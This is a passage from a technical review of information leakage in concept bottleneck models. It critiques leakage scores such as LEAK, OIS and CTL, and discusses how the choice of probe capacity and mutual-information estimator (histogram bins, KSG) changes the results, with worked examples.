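| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% | 14.1 |

A network that received the pixels directly reached 99%.

The second column is the paper's evidence for leakage in hard concepts, but these concepts are related to parity. The weights that define each plane are random numbers between 0 and 1, so every concept roughly measures whether an image contains more than a certain amount of ink. Zeros and sixes usually contain more ink than ones and sevens, so the true 0/1 values are informative about the label. The last column measures leakage better because it subtracts what those values already reveal.

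The amount of leakage also depends on how the network outputs its concepts. In a small synthetic task with three mutually exclusive concepts, a predictor that used the true concepts had 74.5% label accuracy. Using predicted concepts raised accuracy to 95.9% when they were unbounded numbers, but only to 89.5% when a sigmoid restricted them to values between 0 and 1. The concepts and the task were the same in both cases, so label accuracy doesn't depend on the choice of concepts alone.

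### One concept out of ten, or two out of three

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* applied a similar test to relevant concepts. The data were 36,369 knee X-rays, each labelled with an osteoarthritis severity grade and ten concepts that doctors use to assign the grade. The researchers trained CBMs on one concept at a time and compared their errors with those of a predictor that received the true value of the same concept. A bottleneck that passes on only the concept should not do much better than this predictor.

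These are the root mean square errors in the grade for three of the ten concepts and for the full list:

| Model | Concept 1 | Concept 3 | Concept 10 | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concepts | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model's error is almost as low when it predicts the grade from its output for concept 10 alone as when it uses all ten concepts, whereas the true value of concept 10 gives an error of 0.80. That output is supposed to represent one clinical sign, but it must contain most of the information the network uses to predict the grade.

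The paper describes the sequential and independent models as similar to the true-concept predictor, and suggests that independent training may be the only way to get a CBM that works as intended. The sequential results don't quite fit this description. The sequential model's error is lower than the true-concept predictor's for nine of the ten concepts and equal for the other, with differences of up to 0.09 and standard deviations below 0.01. A concept prediction that contains mistakes should not give a lower error than the true value unless it carries extra information. This agrees with what Mahinpei and colleagues later found, that sequential training leaks too.

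The last column shows why a test with the full list can miss leakage. True concepts give an error of 0.16, far lower than any CBM's, because g cannot predict all ten concepts accurately from an X-ray. As with CTL, the error these mistakes add can hide leakage.

Mahinpei and colleagues removed one of three independent concepts from a task like TabularToy, where the concepts are the signs of three hidden numbers and the label is whether at least two are positive. The first two signs determine the label when they agree, but when they differ, the label depends on the third. A predictor given only the first two signs can therefore reach at most 75% accuracy and an AUC of 0.875. A joint CBM trained on only these two concepts had an AUC of 0.999.

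The researchers then measured how well each of the two outputs predicted the missing sign, in an early version of the OIS check. Each had an AUC of about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for chance. Neither output alone comes close to determining the missing sign, but a predictor given both gets nearly every label right. In a third version of the experiment, they added an unnamed output for the missing concept. This output did not reliably learn the concept, and the two named outputs still predicted the missing sign with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69.

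### Soft and hard models on the same concepts

Havasi and colleagues compared soft CBMs with hard ones, which they treat as free of leakage. They used the bird photographs and a set of hospital records in which the concepts, such as "severe fever", explain a warning score. For the birds, they report how often a model identified the species, and how often it got all 112 attributes of a photograph right:

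| Bird model | All attributes right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

(The autoregressive model predicts the attributes one after another and uses the earlier predictions for the later ones, so it can learn which attributes go together.)

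The 0.1% is not as bad as it looks, because a model with 94% accuracy on each attribute would get all 112 right in only about one in a thousand photographs if errors were independent. The first two rows are better evidence of leakage, since joint training with λ = 0.1 adds ten points of species accuracy while attribute accuracy stays the same.

Havasi and colleagues say that leakage also causes the lower attribute accuracy of soft models. But accuracy is also lower in the independent soft model, whose concept predictor never sees the species during training. On the hospital data, the independent soft model and the plain hard model have the same concept accuracy, 38.7%. On the bird data, the researchers trained the soft models for 60 passes through the data and the hard one for 150, which might account for much of the difference.

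They then left out groups of concepts during training. When few groups remained, the soft joint model predicted the label better than the hard one. To test whether this gap came from information outside the concept list, they gave the hard model a side-channel of unnamed 0/1 outputs, 100 for the birds and 20 for the hospital data, which closed the gap. The comparison on the birds is not fully controlled, because the soft models had a linear label predictor and the hard ones had a network with a hidden layer.

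The same work proposes a completeness score for the concept list:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x).

The score is the share of the available label information that the true concepts contain. It is 1 for encodings A and D and 0 for encodings B and C. It doesn't depend on what a CBM's outputs encode, but it does limit the kind of leakage that Makonnen and colleagues measure with I(y; ĉ | c). As a share of the available label information, that leakage can be at most one minus the score.

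On the bird data, completeness reached 1 before label accuracy from true concepts stopped rising. Havasi and colleagues attribute this to annotated attributes that are not visible in the photograph. These attributes improve predictions from true concepts without making the concept list more complete relative to the image.

### The LEAK score

Each of these tests requires someone to choose which concepts to leave out. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* automates this choice in a score called LEAK. It takes a trained model and proceeds as follows:

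1. Compute the correlation between each true concept and the label, and sort the concepts from the least to the most correlated.
2. Take the first ℓ concepts in this order and train two linear classifiers to predict the label, one from the true concepts and one from the predicted concepts.
3. Subtract the F₁ score of the first classifier from that of the second. (F₁ is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall, the share of positive cases that the classifier finds.)
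4. Repeat this for every ℓ from 1 to k, replace negative gaps with 0, and average.
5. Divide by Z, which is 1 minus the average F₁ of the true-concept classifiers.

Suppose there are three concepts. As the subset grows, the true concepts give F₁ scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the predicted concepts give 0.8, 0.9 and 0.85. The gaps are 0.3, 0.3 and −0.05. The negative gap is counted as 0, so the average is 0.2. The true concepts have an average F₁ of 0.667, so Z is 0.333 and LEAK is 0.6. Z is the largest possible average gap, because F₁ cannot exceed 1. LEAK is therefore the share of the possible improvement that the predicted concepts achieve.

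The linear classifiers are support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes by the straight boundary with the widest margin. The table gives LEAK for the four encodings, first with ideal linear SVMs and then with an ideal classifier that can learn any pattern:

| Encoding | Order of concepts | Linear | Any pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | c₁, c₂ | 1 | 1 |
| A | c₂, c₁ | 0 | 0 |
| B | c₁, c₂ | 0 | 1 |
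| B | c₂, c₁ | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | either | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | c₃ last | 0 | 0.5 |

In A, the two concepts are equally correlated with the label, so their order is arbitrary, yet changing it moves the score from one end of the scale to the other. If c₁ comes first, the classifier that uses ĉ₁ also gets the hidden copy of c₂ and predicts the label perfectly. If c₂ comes first, its pure output gives no advantage over the true concept, and once ĉ₁ is added, the true concepts determine the label too. On real data, a tiny difference in correlation could decide the order and therefore the score.

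A concept's position also matters because each subset contains all the earlier ones. A leak in the first of 39 concepts can affect all 39 gaps, but a leak in the thirtieth can affect only ten.

In B, the label is 0, 1, 1 and 0 as ĉ₁ rises through its four values, so a linear SVM finds no useful boundary. In C and D, the information is in an XOR of two outputs, which a linear classifier can't recover either. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the score can miss non-linear leakage. Its statement that a LEAK of zero means the outputs provide no more label information than the true concepts is therefore correct only for information that a linear classifier can use.

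The paper also doesn't describe the sorting step in enough detail. It doesn't specify whether the correlations are absolute. If they are signed and the label is "male", a concept like "wearing lipstick" would come near the start of the list, as if it were irrelevant, because its correlation is strongly negative. With 200 bird species, the species numbers are arbitrary, so a correlation with the label makes little sense unless it is defined separately for each species.

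### Concepts annotated by foundation models

The paper uses LEAK to compare an ordinary CBM with four models that get their concept annotations from large pretrained vision-language models instead of people. LaBo and LF-CBM use CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text. VLG-CBM uses Grounding DINO, which locates objects from a description. The researchers built the fourth model, Naïve, as a baseline. It learns from yes/no answers given by LLaVA, a chatbot-like model.

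The comparison covers Shapes3D (is there a red pill in the image?), CelebA (is the celebrity male or female?) and the birds. All models use the same human-written concept lists. The first number in each cell is the F₁ score for the label and the second is LEAK:

| Model | Shapes3D | CelebA | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.99, 0.18 | 0.95, 0.41 | 0.69, 0.10 |
| Naïve | 0.54, 0.14 | 0.95, 0.99 | 0.66, 0.02 |
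| LaBo | 0.76, 0.81 | 0.97, 0.42 | 0.27, 0.01 |
| LF-CBM | 0.96, 0.64 | 0.99, 0.53 | 0.68, 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52, 0.06 | 0.98, 0.92 | 0.60, 0.02 |

The high scores of LaBo and LF-CBM on Shapes3D are plausible. Each LaBo output is the similarity between the image's CLIP vector and the vector of a concept description, which gives the image's position along one direction. LF-CBM learns its directions in the same vector space. These outputs resemble the probabilities for random concepts in the digit experiment. A few dozen outputs preserve a lot of information about the image, whatever concept descriptions are used.

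Naïve's 0.99 on CelebA probably has a different cause. The question to LLaVA began with the image's class, which in CelebA is the celebrity's gender. LLaVA's answers about whether a person was wearing lipstick or had big lips could therefore reflect the label as well as the picture, and a concept network that learned from those answers would reproduce the label's influence.

The LEAK of 0.99 is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. All gaps on CelebA were positive or zero, so the classifiers would need an average F₁ of about 0.99 or more over all subsets to produce it. Naïve's label predictor reached only 0.95 with all 39 concepts. The two figures may come from different versions of F₁ or different data.

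Every LEAK value on the birds is low, but this is weak evidence of purity. LF-CBM identifies the species about as well as the ordinary CBM, although its concept outputs match the annotations far less well, with an average concept score of 0.25 against 0.91. (The paper calls these scores AUCs, but several are far below 0.5, the value for guessing, so they may be areas under a different curve.) Much of the species information in LF-CBM's outputs must therefore have little to do with the concepts they are named after. Its LEAK is still only 0.01, because the true attributes are enough to determine the species. Once a subset of those attributes predicts the species well, a model that makes ordinary mistakes has a negative gap, which LEAK counts as zero.

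The individual gaps are more useful than the average. On CelebA, the CBM and LaBo have nearly the same LEAK, but LaBo's leakage is spread thinly over all concepts, while the CBM's comes mostly from a few, especially "big lips" and "bald". All models also have a positive gap with all 39 concepts, so their outputs must contain information about gender that a linear classifier can't get from the annotations. This information may come from unannotated features of the image.

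### Information present and information used

LEAK, OIS, NIS, CTL and ICL all train their own classifiers instead of using the model's label predictor. Two models with the same concept outputs therefore get the same scores, even if one of them doesn't use the leaked information.

A small linear example makes the difference concrete. Suppose the label y equals c₁, a fair bit, and c₂ is an empty concept like "is a four", always 0. The output ĉ₁ is pure, 0.1 when c₁ is absent and 0.9 when it is present. The output ĉ₂ leaks the label, with 0.05 when y = 0 and 0.15 when y = 1. Two label predictors use these outputs, and each chooses label 1 if its score is above zero:

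| | Formula | Score if y = 0 | Score if y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First predictor | 10ĉ₁ + 0ĉ₂ − 5 | −4 | 4 |
| Second predictor | 0ĉ₁ + 80ĉ₂ − 8 | −4 | 4 |

The two predictors give identical scores for every input, and both are always right. If the uninformative c₂ comes first in the order, LEAK is 1, its maximum, for both models. The CTL of ĉ₂ is also 1. But the first predictor uses only ĉ₁, while the second uses only the leaked information in ĉ₂. If a user sets ĉ₁ to the opposite value, the first predictor changes its label and the second doesn't. If she sets ĉ₂ to its true value of 0, the first is unaffected, but the second outputs label 0 for every input.

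Training often penalises the sum of squared weights, which favours a predictor close to the first of the two. Among all predictors with the same gap of 8 between the two scores, the one with the smallest penalty has weights of about 9.85 and 1.23. The leak accounts for only 1.5% of its gap, because ĉ₂ varies much less than ĉ₁ and would need a large weight to have the same effect. The penalty no longer limits the leak's effect when the legitimate concepts can't predict the label, as in the parity experiment, because the predictor can then learn only from the leak.

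Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025), in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define a model as leaking when relevant information doesn't support its decisions. Their score, Irrelevant Concept Contribution (ICC), concerns the role of irrelevant concepts in those decisions. In the example, such a quantity should be zero for the first predictor and large for the second, even though every score computed from the outputs alone is the same for both.

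Schoen and colleagues use ICC to compare bottleneck architectures, training strategies and ways of making the final decision. Their main finding is that a model can match the best image classifiers on commonly used data sets while relying only on relevant concepts that contribute positively to the decision. If this holds up, a model doesn't need irrelevant concepts to be accurate, but its outputs for relevant concepts may still be impure. For example, "black wings" is a relevant concept for identifying crows, but its output could also encode the species. ICC isn't designed to detect this because it measures what irrelevant concepts contribute.

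They also call ICC the first metric that directly quantifies leakage in CBMs. This claim holds only if "directly" is read narrowly, because Ragkousis and Parbhoo's tree-based measure appeared in 2024 and LEAK appeared several months before ICC.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* includes an earlier comparison of how models use concepts. For the bird models, it measured how strongly each concept affected each predicted species, and compared the results with those of a predictor given the true concepts. The R² was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint one, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two CBMs agreed even less with each other, at 0.07. This fits the idea that joint models use their concepts to carry other information. But low agreement can also occur without leakage, because when attributes are correlated, many different sets of weights can give the same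 predictions.

### Withheld attributes as the target

The irrelevant-concept test keeps the label and chooses concepts that should not predict it. The withheld-attribute test in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Almudévar and colleagues, instead keeps the ordinary concepts and replaces the label with a withheld attribute.

This test detects information that no label-based test can find. If u is the withheld attribute, encodings B and C both score 100%, because their outputs determine u and the true concepts carry no information about it. If r is withheld, C and D score 100%, although r is a coin flip that on its own is unrelated to the label or any annotated concept. A has no hidden unannotated bit, so it scores 0 for any attribute independent of c₁ and c₂.

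The test can only withhold attributes that have been annotated. For the bird photographs, it can check whether the outputs reveal a leg colour that the researchers left off the concept list, but it can't check whether they reveal the lighting or the type of branch unless someone has labelled the photographs for it.

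## How the capacity of the probe changes a score

Most leakage scores depend on the choice of classifier, or probe. In encoding B, for instance, the linear classifiers of LEAK detect no leakage, while a more flexible classifier predicts the label perfectly from the same outputs. Although a strong probe can find information that a weak one misses, the model's own label predictor may be unable to use that information. In many CBMs, that predictor is a single linear layer, which couldn't use the hidden bit in B.

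### A test of probe sizes on dSprites

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues checked how much OIS and NIS depend on the size of the probe. They took two joint CBMs trained on the dSprites images with independent concepts, one with probabilities and one with logits, and recomputed both scores with different numbers of hidden units in the probes. OIS was close to constant at about 32 units and above, and NIS at about 16 and above. They conclude that other researchers can use the scores without tuning the probes.

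This is reassuring for those two models, but the test varied only the probe's width. It kept the type of probe and the training procedure fixed, including the 25 epochs for OIS. A flat curve could therefore mean either that the representation has no more information to extract or that this training procedure can't extract it.

The NIS result may also not hold for longer concept lists. The classifier predicts only five concepts in dSprites, but a single classifier for the birds, which the published definition suggests, would have to pass all the information about 112 attributes through layers of 20 units.

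### A perfect probe on the hand-built representation

The impure representation that the same researchers built by hand is a harder test, because the right answer is known. Each output lies in one of 16 slots that encode the other four concepts, so a perfect probe can read every concept from any output. (The calculations in the rest of this subsection were made for this text and don't appear in the paper.)

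With a correlation of 0.25 between the hidden variables, two true concepts agree in 58% of cases (1/2 + arcsin(0.25)/π), so one predicts another with an AUC of 0.58. A perfect probe would have an AUC of 1, so each of the 20 off-diagonal entries of the purity matrix would differ from its baseline by 0.42, and the diagonal entries wouldn't differ at all. Therefore

OIS = (2/5) × √(20 × 0.42²) = 0.75.

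The paper reports 0.226. To produce that score, the probes must have had a typical off-diagonal AUC of only about 0.7.

Simply ranking the examples by the raw output ĉᵢ, without a probe, would have done better. Within each band, the upper eight slots all have the same value for one of the other concepts and the lower eight have the opposite value, so the ranking contains a good deal of information about that concept. The AUCs for the four other concepts are 0.82, 0.74, 0.69 and 0.67, and the OIS is 0.29. Any linear probe with a positive weight gives the same ranking. The neural networks therefore extracted less information than a linear probe would have, presumably because their predictions levelled off or fell in parts of a band where they should have risen.

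The paper's appendix describes how the researchers computed the older disentanglement scores in this experiment, but it doesn't mention a special probe for OIS. They presumably used their standard one, which has a single hidden layer of 32 units. With one number as input, this network computes a curve made of straight pieces with at most 32 bends. The most finely encoded concept alternates between present and absent from one slot to the next, so the curve has to turn 30 times to follow it, which the network can just about do.

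Learning it is another matter. Each band is 0.05 wide and each slot about 0.003. To go from 12% confidence in one slot to 88% in the next, the network's unbounded score has to rise by 4 over that distance, which is a slope of about 1,300. Reversing the slope at the next slot takes a hidden unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are both around 50, whereas such weights usually start below 1. (AUC depends only on the ranking, so gentler turns would also do, but they'd still have to be in the right places.)

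With 2,400 training examples in batches of 128, 25 epochs take 475 updates. If the researchers trained the probes like several of their other networks, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001, a weight would move by roughly half a unit in total. Adding hidden units wouldn't help much with that, but training for longer or stretching each band before training might.

The 2,400 examples give about 75 per slot, so the amount of data isn't the obstacle. A decision tree could split the range at the slot boundaries, however narrow the slots. This may partly explain why Makonnen and colleagues found the tree-based XGBoost the most reliable of their classifiers.

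### Usable information

If a score depends this much on the probe, it can't simply be an estimate of mutual information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that includes the probe. They start from a *predictive family* V, the set of all classifiers that someone is allowed to use, such as all linear ones. The remaining uncertainty about Y is the lowest average cost that any member of the family achieves:

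H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[X](Y).

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that f gives to the correct answer. The *usable information* is the reduction in this cost from having X as input instead of no input, written ∅:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

The family V must also allow a classifier to ignore its input, so that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible classifier, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

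Two of the constructed encodings show how far the values can differ:

| What the probe predicts | Linear probe | Any probe |
|---|---|---|
| c₂ from ĉ₁ in A | 0.01 bits, AUC 0.75 | 1 bit, AUC 1 |
| y from ĉ₁ in B | 0 bits, AUC 0.5 | 1 bit, AUC 1 |

In A, the linear probe extracts only 1% of the information, but its AUC is halfway between chance and perfect. AUC depends only on how the probe ranks the examples, while the number of bits also depends on how confident the probe can be. Restricting the probe to be linear would therefore halve the OIS for A but remove almost all of the usable information.

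Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase when one processes the data. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages, which contain the same information before and after decryption, although a reader can use much more of it afterwards. A CBM can similarly make the information in its concepts more usable. In the case where the label is c₁ XOR c₂ and joint training distorts the outputs, the conditional measure I(y; ĉ | c) is 0. However, a linear predictor gets no usable information about the label from the true concepts, but a full bit from the distorted outputs, which it only has to add.

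*Usable* information beyond the true concepts is therefore 1 bit in this case. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) restates the theory and includes this conditional form, the information usable beyond some variable W. When W is the true concepts, this is what the two-classifier estimate of Makonnen and colleagues measures with limited classifiers. The conditional form also better explains why the model distorted its outputs, which was to make existing information easier to use.

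Limiting the probe has a more predictable effect on scores that compare a single output with a single true concept. A true concept is 0 or 1, and even logistic regression can assign the right probability to each value, so the baseline is the same for every reasonable probe. Only the term for the predicted concept falls when the probe is too weak, so a weak probe understates leakage in the off-diagonal entries of OIS, apart from random error. With several true concepts as input, as in the XOR case, a weak probe can raise the score.

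A large family has a cost too. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error in estimating usable information from N examples is at most

4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N),

where R measures how easily the family can fit random noise and B is the largest absolute log probability (in natural units) that its classifiers can give. A richer family has a larger R and can overfit, while a poorer one may not contain the relation at all. As a numerical guarantee the bound is weak. With 2,400 examples, δ = 0.05 and no predicted probability below 1%, the second term alone is two thirds of a bit, which is more than most of the leaks anyone wants to measure.

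### Control tasks

Researchers studying language models debated this question about probes before researchers studying concept bottlenecks did. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a successful probe has read something from the representation or has just learned the task itself. They used ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector, and trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from these vectors, choosing from 45 tags.

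For comparison they made a *control task* in which every distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it throughout. A probe can learn this only by memorising which word has which tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
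| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network is barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags but far better at memorising. Hewitt and Liang therefore recommend probes with high accuracy and high selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer improved selectivity, but dropout, the most popular way to limit a probe's capacity, didn't do so reliably.

Shuffling a CBM's concept labels among the photographs and retraining the probe doesn't reproduce the control task. The random tags in that task are learnable because the same words appear in the test set with the same tags. Shuffled concept labels have no such regularity, so the held-out AUC will average 0.5 for a probe of any size. Shuffling does show how much random error is in the score, which is useful for a score like OIS that such error inflates.

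A closer analogue would be to assign a random yes/no value to each of the 200 bird species and train a probe to predict it. When the probe's input is all 112 outputs, even clean ones nearly identify the species, so success shows that the probe can memorise the values. But a clean output for "black wings" can't distinguish one black-winged species from another, so if a probe can predict their random values from that output alone, the output contains species information that it shouldn't. Subtracting this probe's success from the score to correct for capacity would therefore remove the leakage that the score is meant to measure.

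The hand-built representation is an extreme case of this. If each of the 32 combinations of concepts gets a random value, a perfect probe can predict both that value and the other concepts from any one impure output, so the selectivity is zero even though the leakage is complete.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises the same objection for language models. Its probing method reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison. Other evidence in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this contradiction to the assumption that a representation can't contain the information needed for a random task. ELMo's vectors do contain that information, because they contain the identity of the word, and concept outputs may similarly contain the identity of the class.

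Control tasks are still a standard check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as the way to tell whether a probe's accuracy comes from the representation. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses two kinds of randomised control and divides by the spread of each, because they differ more in spread than in average. The same approach works well for concept outputs, since an OIS of 8% is stronger evidence of impurity if shuffled labels give 5% ± 0.5 than if they give 5% ± 3.

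### The strongest probe

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject the preference for simple probes. A probe's average −log p can't be lower than the true conditional entropy, so subtracting that average from H(Y) gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, learning the task is no different from finding the information in the representation. They also object to selectivity because the best possible model for a control task is a pure memoriser, and they see no reason to penalise memorising.

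For leakage between single concepts, this argument is quite strong. One can calculate I(cᵢ; cⱼ) for two annotated concepts by counting, so a lower bound on I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ) gives a lower bound on the surplus, apart from sampling error. If the best of twenty probes finds a copy of "black tail" in the "black wings" output, the copy is there, and nineteen failures don't change that. (One has to choose the best probe on validation data and score it on new data, or the best of twenty will partly be luck.)

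The bound no longer holds when both terms of the difference have to be estimated with a classifier. Pimentel and colleagues found this when they compared BERT, a language model whose vectors depend on the whole sentence, with vectors that depend only on the word. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information, because one can recover the word from them. They trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best, but BERT's estimate was still lower in six of eleven languages, by 0.13 bits in Turkish. They attribute these negative differences to limited training data.

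A deeper difficulty, according to Pimentel and colleagues, is that probing with a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the representation. They point out that BERT almost certainly gives different vectors to different sentences, so an unlimited probe could reconstruct the sentence from its vectors. The vectors would therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself.

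The same argument applies with more force to a soft CBM. Its output for "black wings" is a number with many digits, computed from the photograph. If no two photographs get exactly the same number, an unlimited probe could in principle identify the photograph from this one output, and therefore the species and all 112 attributes. Every soft or logit CBM would then have close to the maximum leakage, whether or not it was trained jointly. This can't be what anyone means by leakage, so the definition has to limit the probe. Pimentel and colleagues reach a similar view. They suggest that research should focus on how easily the information can be extracted, and leave it to others to define ease of extraction.

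### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) defines a score that takes the complexity of the probe into account. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels. The *description length* is the number of bits she needs to send him all the labels. She needs fewer bits if the representations predict the labels well, but Bob also needs the probe, so a more complicated probe makes the message longer.

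They calculate the length in two ways. The *variational code* adds the cost of sending the probe's weights to the cost of the labels. The *online code* avoids sending any weights. Alice sends a first small block of t₁ labels without using the representations, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

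L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1),

where pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well produces a long code, even if its final accuracy is perfect.

In one test on ELMo's lowest layer, a probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, 96.3% against 93.7%. The variational code was still shorter for the real tags, at 163 kilobits against 267. Across ten probe settings, accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order eight times, and description length never did. The random seed also changed which of ELMo's two upper layers had the higher accuracy. The first layer scored 97.48% against the second's 97.31% with one seed, and 97.38% against 97.48% with another, while their code lengths stayed well apart.

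*Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) is the closest precedent for using the online code on unwanted information. It applies the code to text representations to measure how hard it is to recover a writer's demographic attributes from them. For a CBM, the surplus would be the number of bits saved by using ĉᵢ instead of cᵢ to send cⱼ.

A perfect probe can give an AUC of 1 for two leaks that take very different numbers of bits to describe. This example uses 3,000 examples and a simple learner, which keeps a separate tally for each distinct value or slot of the output and predicts a label with probability (times seen + 1)/(total + 2). If a slot always has the same label, sending the labels of its n examples takes log₂(n + 1) bits. In encoding A, ĉ₁ has four values with 750 examples each, so sending c₂ takes 38 bits. In the hand-built impure representation,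 an output has 32 slots with about 94 examples each, so sending another concept takes about 210 bits, more than five times as many. Sending the labels without using the output would take up to 3,000 bits.

This example assumes a learner that can locate the slots. A small network that never learns to locate them would need most of the 3,000 bits, so description length also depends on the kind of probe. Voita and Titov varied the size and depth of one type of network, and their results were stable within that type. Their method does reward a probe for learning quickly. This is closer to what matters in a CBM, because the label predictor also has to learn any leak it uses from a limited number of examples.

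### What to report

These positions conflict less once one separates two questions. The first is whether an output contains a copy of another concept at all, which calls for the best probe the data can support. The second is whether the label predictor could use a leak, which calls for a probe no stronger than that predictor. A single score from a single probe is not a very good measure for either question.

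A curve of scores over probe sizes covers both. For language models, *Pareto Probing* (2020) similarly recommends plotting accuracy against probe complexity and comparing representations by the best trade-offs they allow. The curve should start with a linear probe and extend to large networks and at least one tree-based method, and the researchers should also vary how long they train the probes. In theory, a larger family of probes never finds less, so a falling curve is a warning of training problems or overfitting. For the hand-built representation, the drop from 0.29 with the linear probe to 0.226 with the network would have been such a warning.

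Each point on the curve needs several runs with different seeds for both the data split and the probe's starting weights. Retraining the CBM is a separate source of variation, and mixing it with the variation from these seeds makes it impossible to tell whether a difference comes from the models or from the measurement. Training the same probes on shuffled labels shows how large a score arises by chance.

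One probe on the curve should have the same inputs and form as the label predictor. For the bird model of Koh and colleagues, this is a linear probe on the logits of all the concepts, because leakage that only a deep network can extract has no direct effect on that model's species predictions. The tree method of Ragkousis and Parbhoo needs no outside probe, because the tree is itself the label predictor. For other CBMs, a matched probe is the nearest equivalent. It measures the leakage that the label predictor could use, which may be more than it actually uses.

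## How the mutual-information estimator changes a score

CTL and ICL use an estimate of mutual information instead of a trained probe, and the choice of estimator affects their scores much as the choice of probe affects OIS. For two annotated concepts, one can estimate it by counting how often each combination of values occurs. Counting fails for a soft or logit CBM because almost every photograph gets its own output value, so even random outputs would seem to determine the species.

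An estimator therefore has to treat nearby values as alike. A histogram does this with fixed bins, and a nearest-neighbour estimator lets the distances between examples set the resolution. (The classifier-based estimates of Makonnen and colleagues leave the decision to the classifier, which is one reason why their results depend on it.)

### Histogram bins

Encoding A shows what can go wrong in both directions. Suppose each of its four ĉ₁ values varies a little, as it would in a trained network, so that ĉ₁ spreads evenly over 0 to 0.1 for 00, 0.1 to 0.2 for 01, 0.8 to 0.9 for 10 and 0.9 to 1 for 11. A pure output spreads evenly over 0 to 0.2 when c₁ is absent and over 0.8 to 1 when it is present. The two outputs have the same overall distribution, but Encoding A's output determines c₂, while the pure output is unrelated to it.

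These are the average estimates of the information about c₂, in bits, from 1,000 examples and bins of equal width:

| Bins between 0 and 1 | Impure ĉ₁ (true value 1) | Pure output (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

With two bins, the leak goes undetected because 00 and 01 fall into the same bin. Ten bins give the right answer for both outputs. With 10,000 bins, most examples are alone in their bin, so the bin appears to determine c₂ and the clean output scores almost as badly as the leaking one.

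The invented information is roughly

(occupied bins − 1) × (values of the other variable − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits,

where N is the number of examples. It grows quickly with the number of classes. For 200 bird species and 5,800 photographs, an output that occupies only eight bins gets about 0.17 bits of species information from nothing, or 0.02 on the scale of CTL. Subtracting the true concept's value hardly helps, because a true concept has only two values and its own estimate has a much smaller error.

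There is no general rule for choosing the best bins. *Information Propagation and Encoding in Solids* (2026), a study of mechanical systems, notes that many adaptive binning schemes exist but that it is unclear which is least biased. The study uses the nearest-neighbour estimator instead, as Parisini and colleagues do for CTL and ICL.

### The nearest-neighbour estimator

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, proposed two closely related versions of what people now call the KSG estimator. The software library scikit-learn implements the first of them as follows, for N examples that each have two values, x and y:

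1. Choose a number of neighbours k. Parisini and colleagues use three, which is also scikit-learn's default.
2. Plot each example as a point. The distance between two points is the larger of their differences in x and in y. For each point, find the distance ε to its k-th nearest neighbour.
3. Count the other points whose x differs by less than ε, whatever their y. Call this number nₓ. Count n_y in the same way.
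4. Average over all points and compute

I = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(nₓ + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)].

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm. For example, ψ(3) is 0.92 and ψ(1,000) is 6.91. The result is in *nats*, and one nat is 1.44 bits.

The counts show whether examples close in x are also close in y. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and k = 3. If x and y are independent and evenly spread, the square that reaches the third neighbour is fairly wide, so about 50 points fall within its width in x and about 50 within its height in y. The last term is then about 7.83, which cancels the first two and leaves an estimate near zero. If y is a copy of x, the same points are close in both, so both counts are 2 and the estimate is 5.98 nats, or 8.6 bits.

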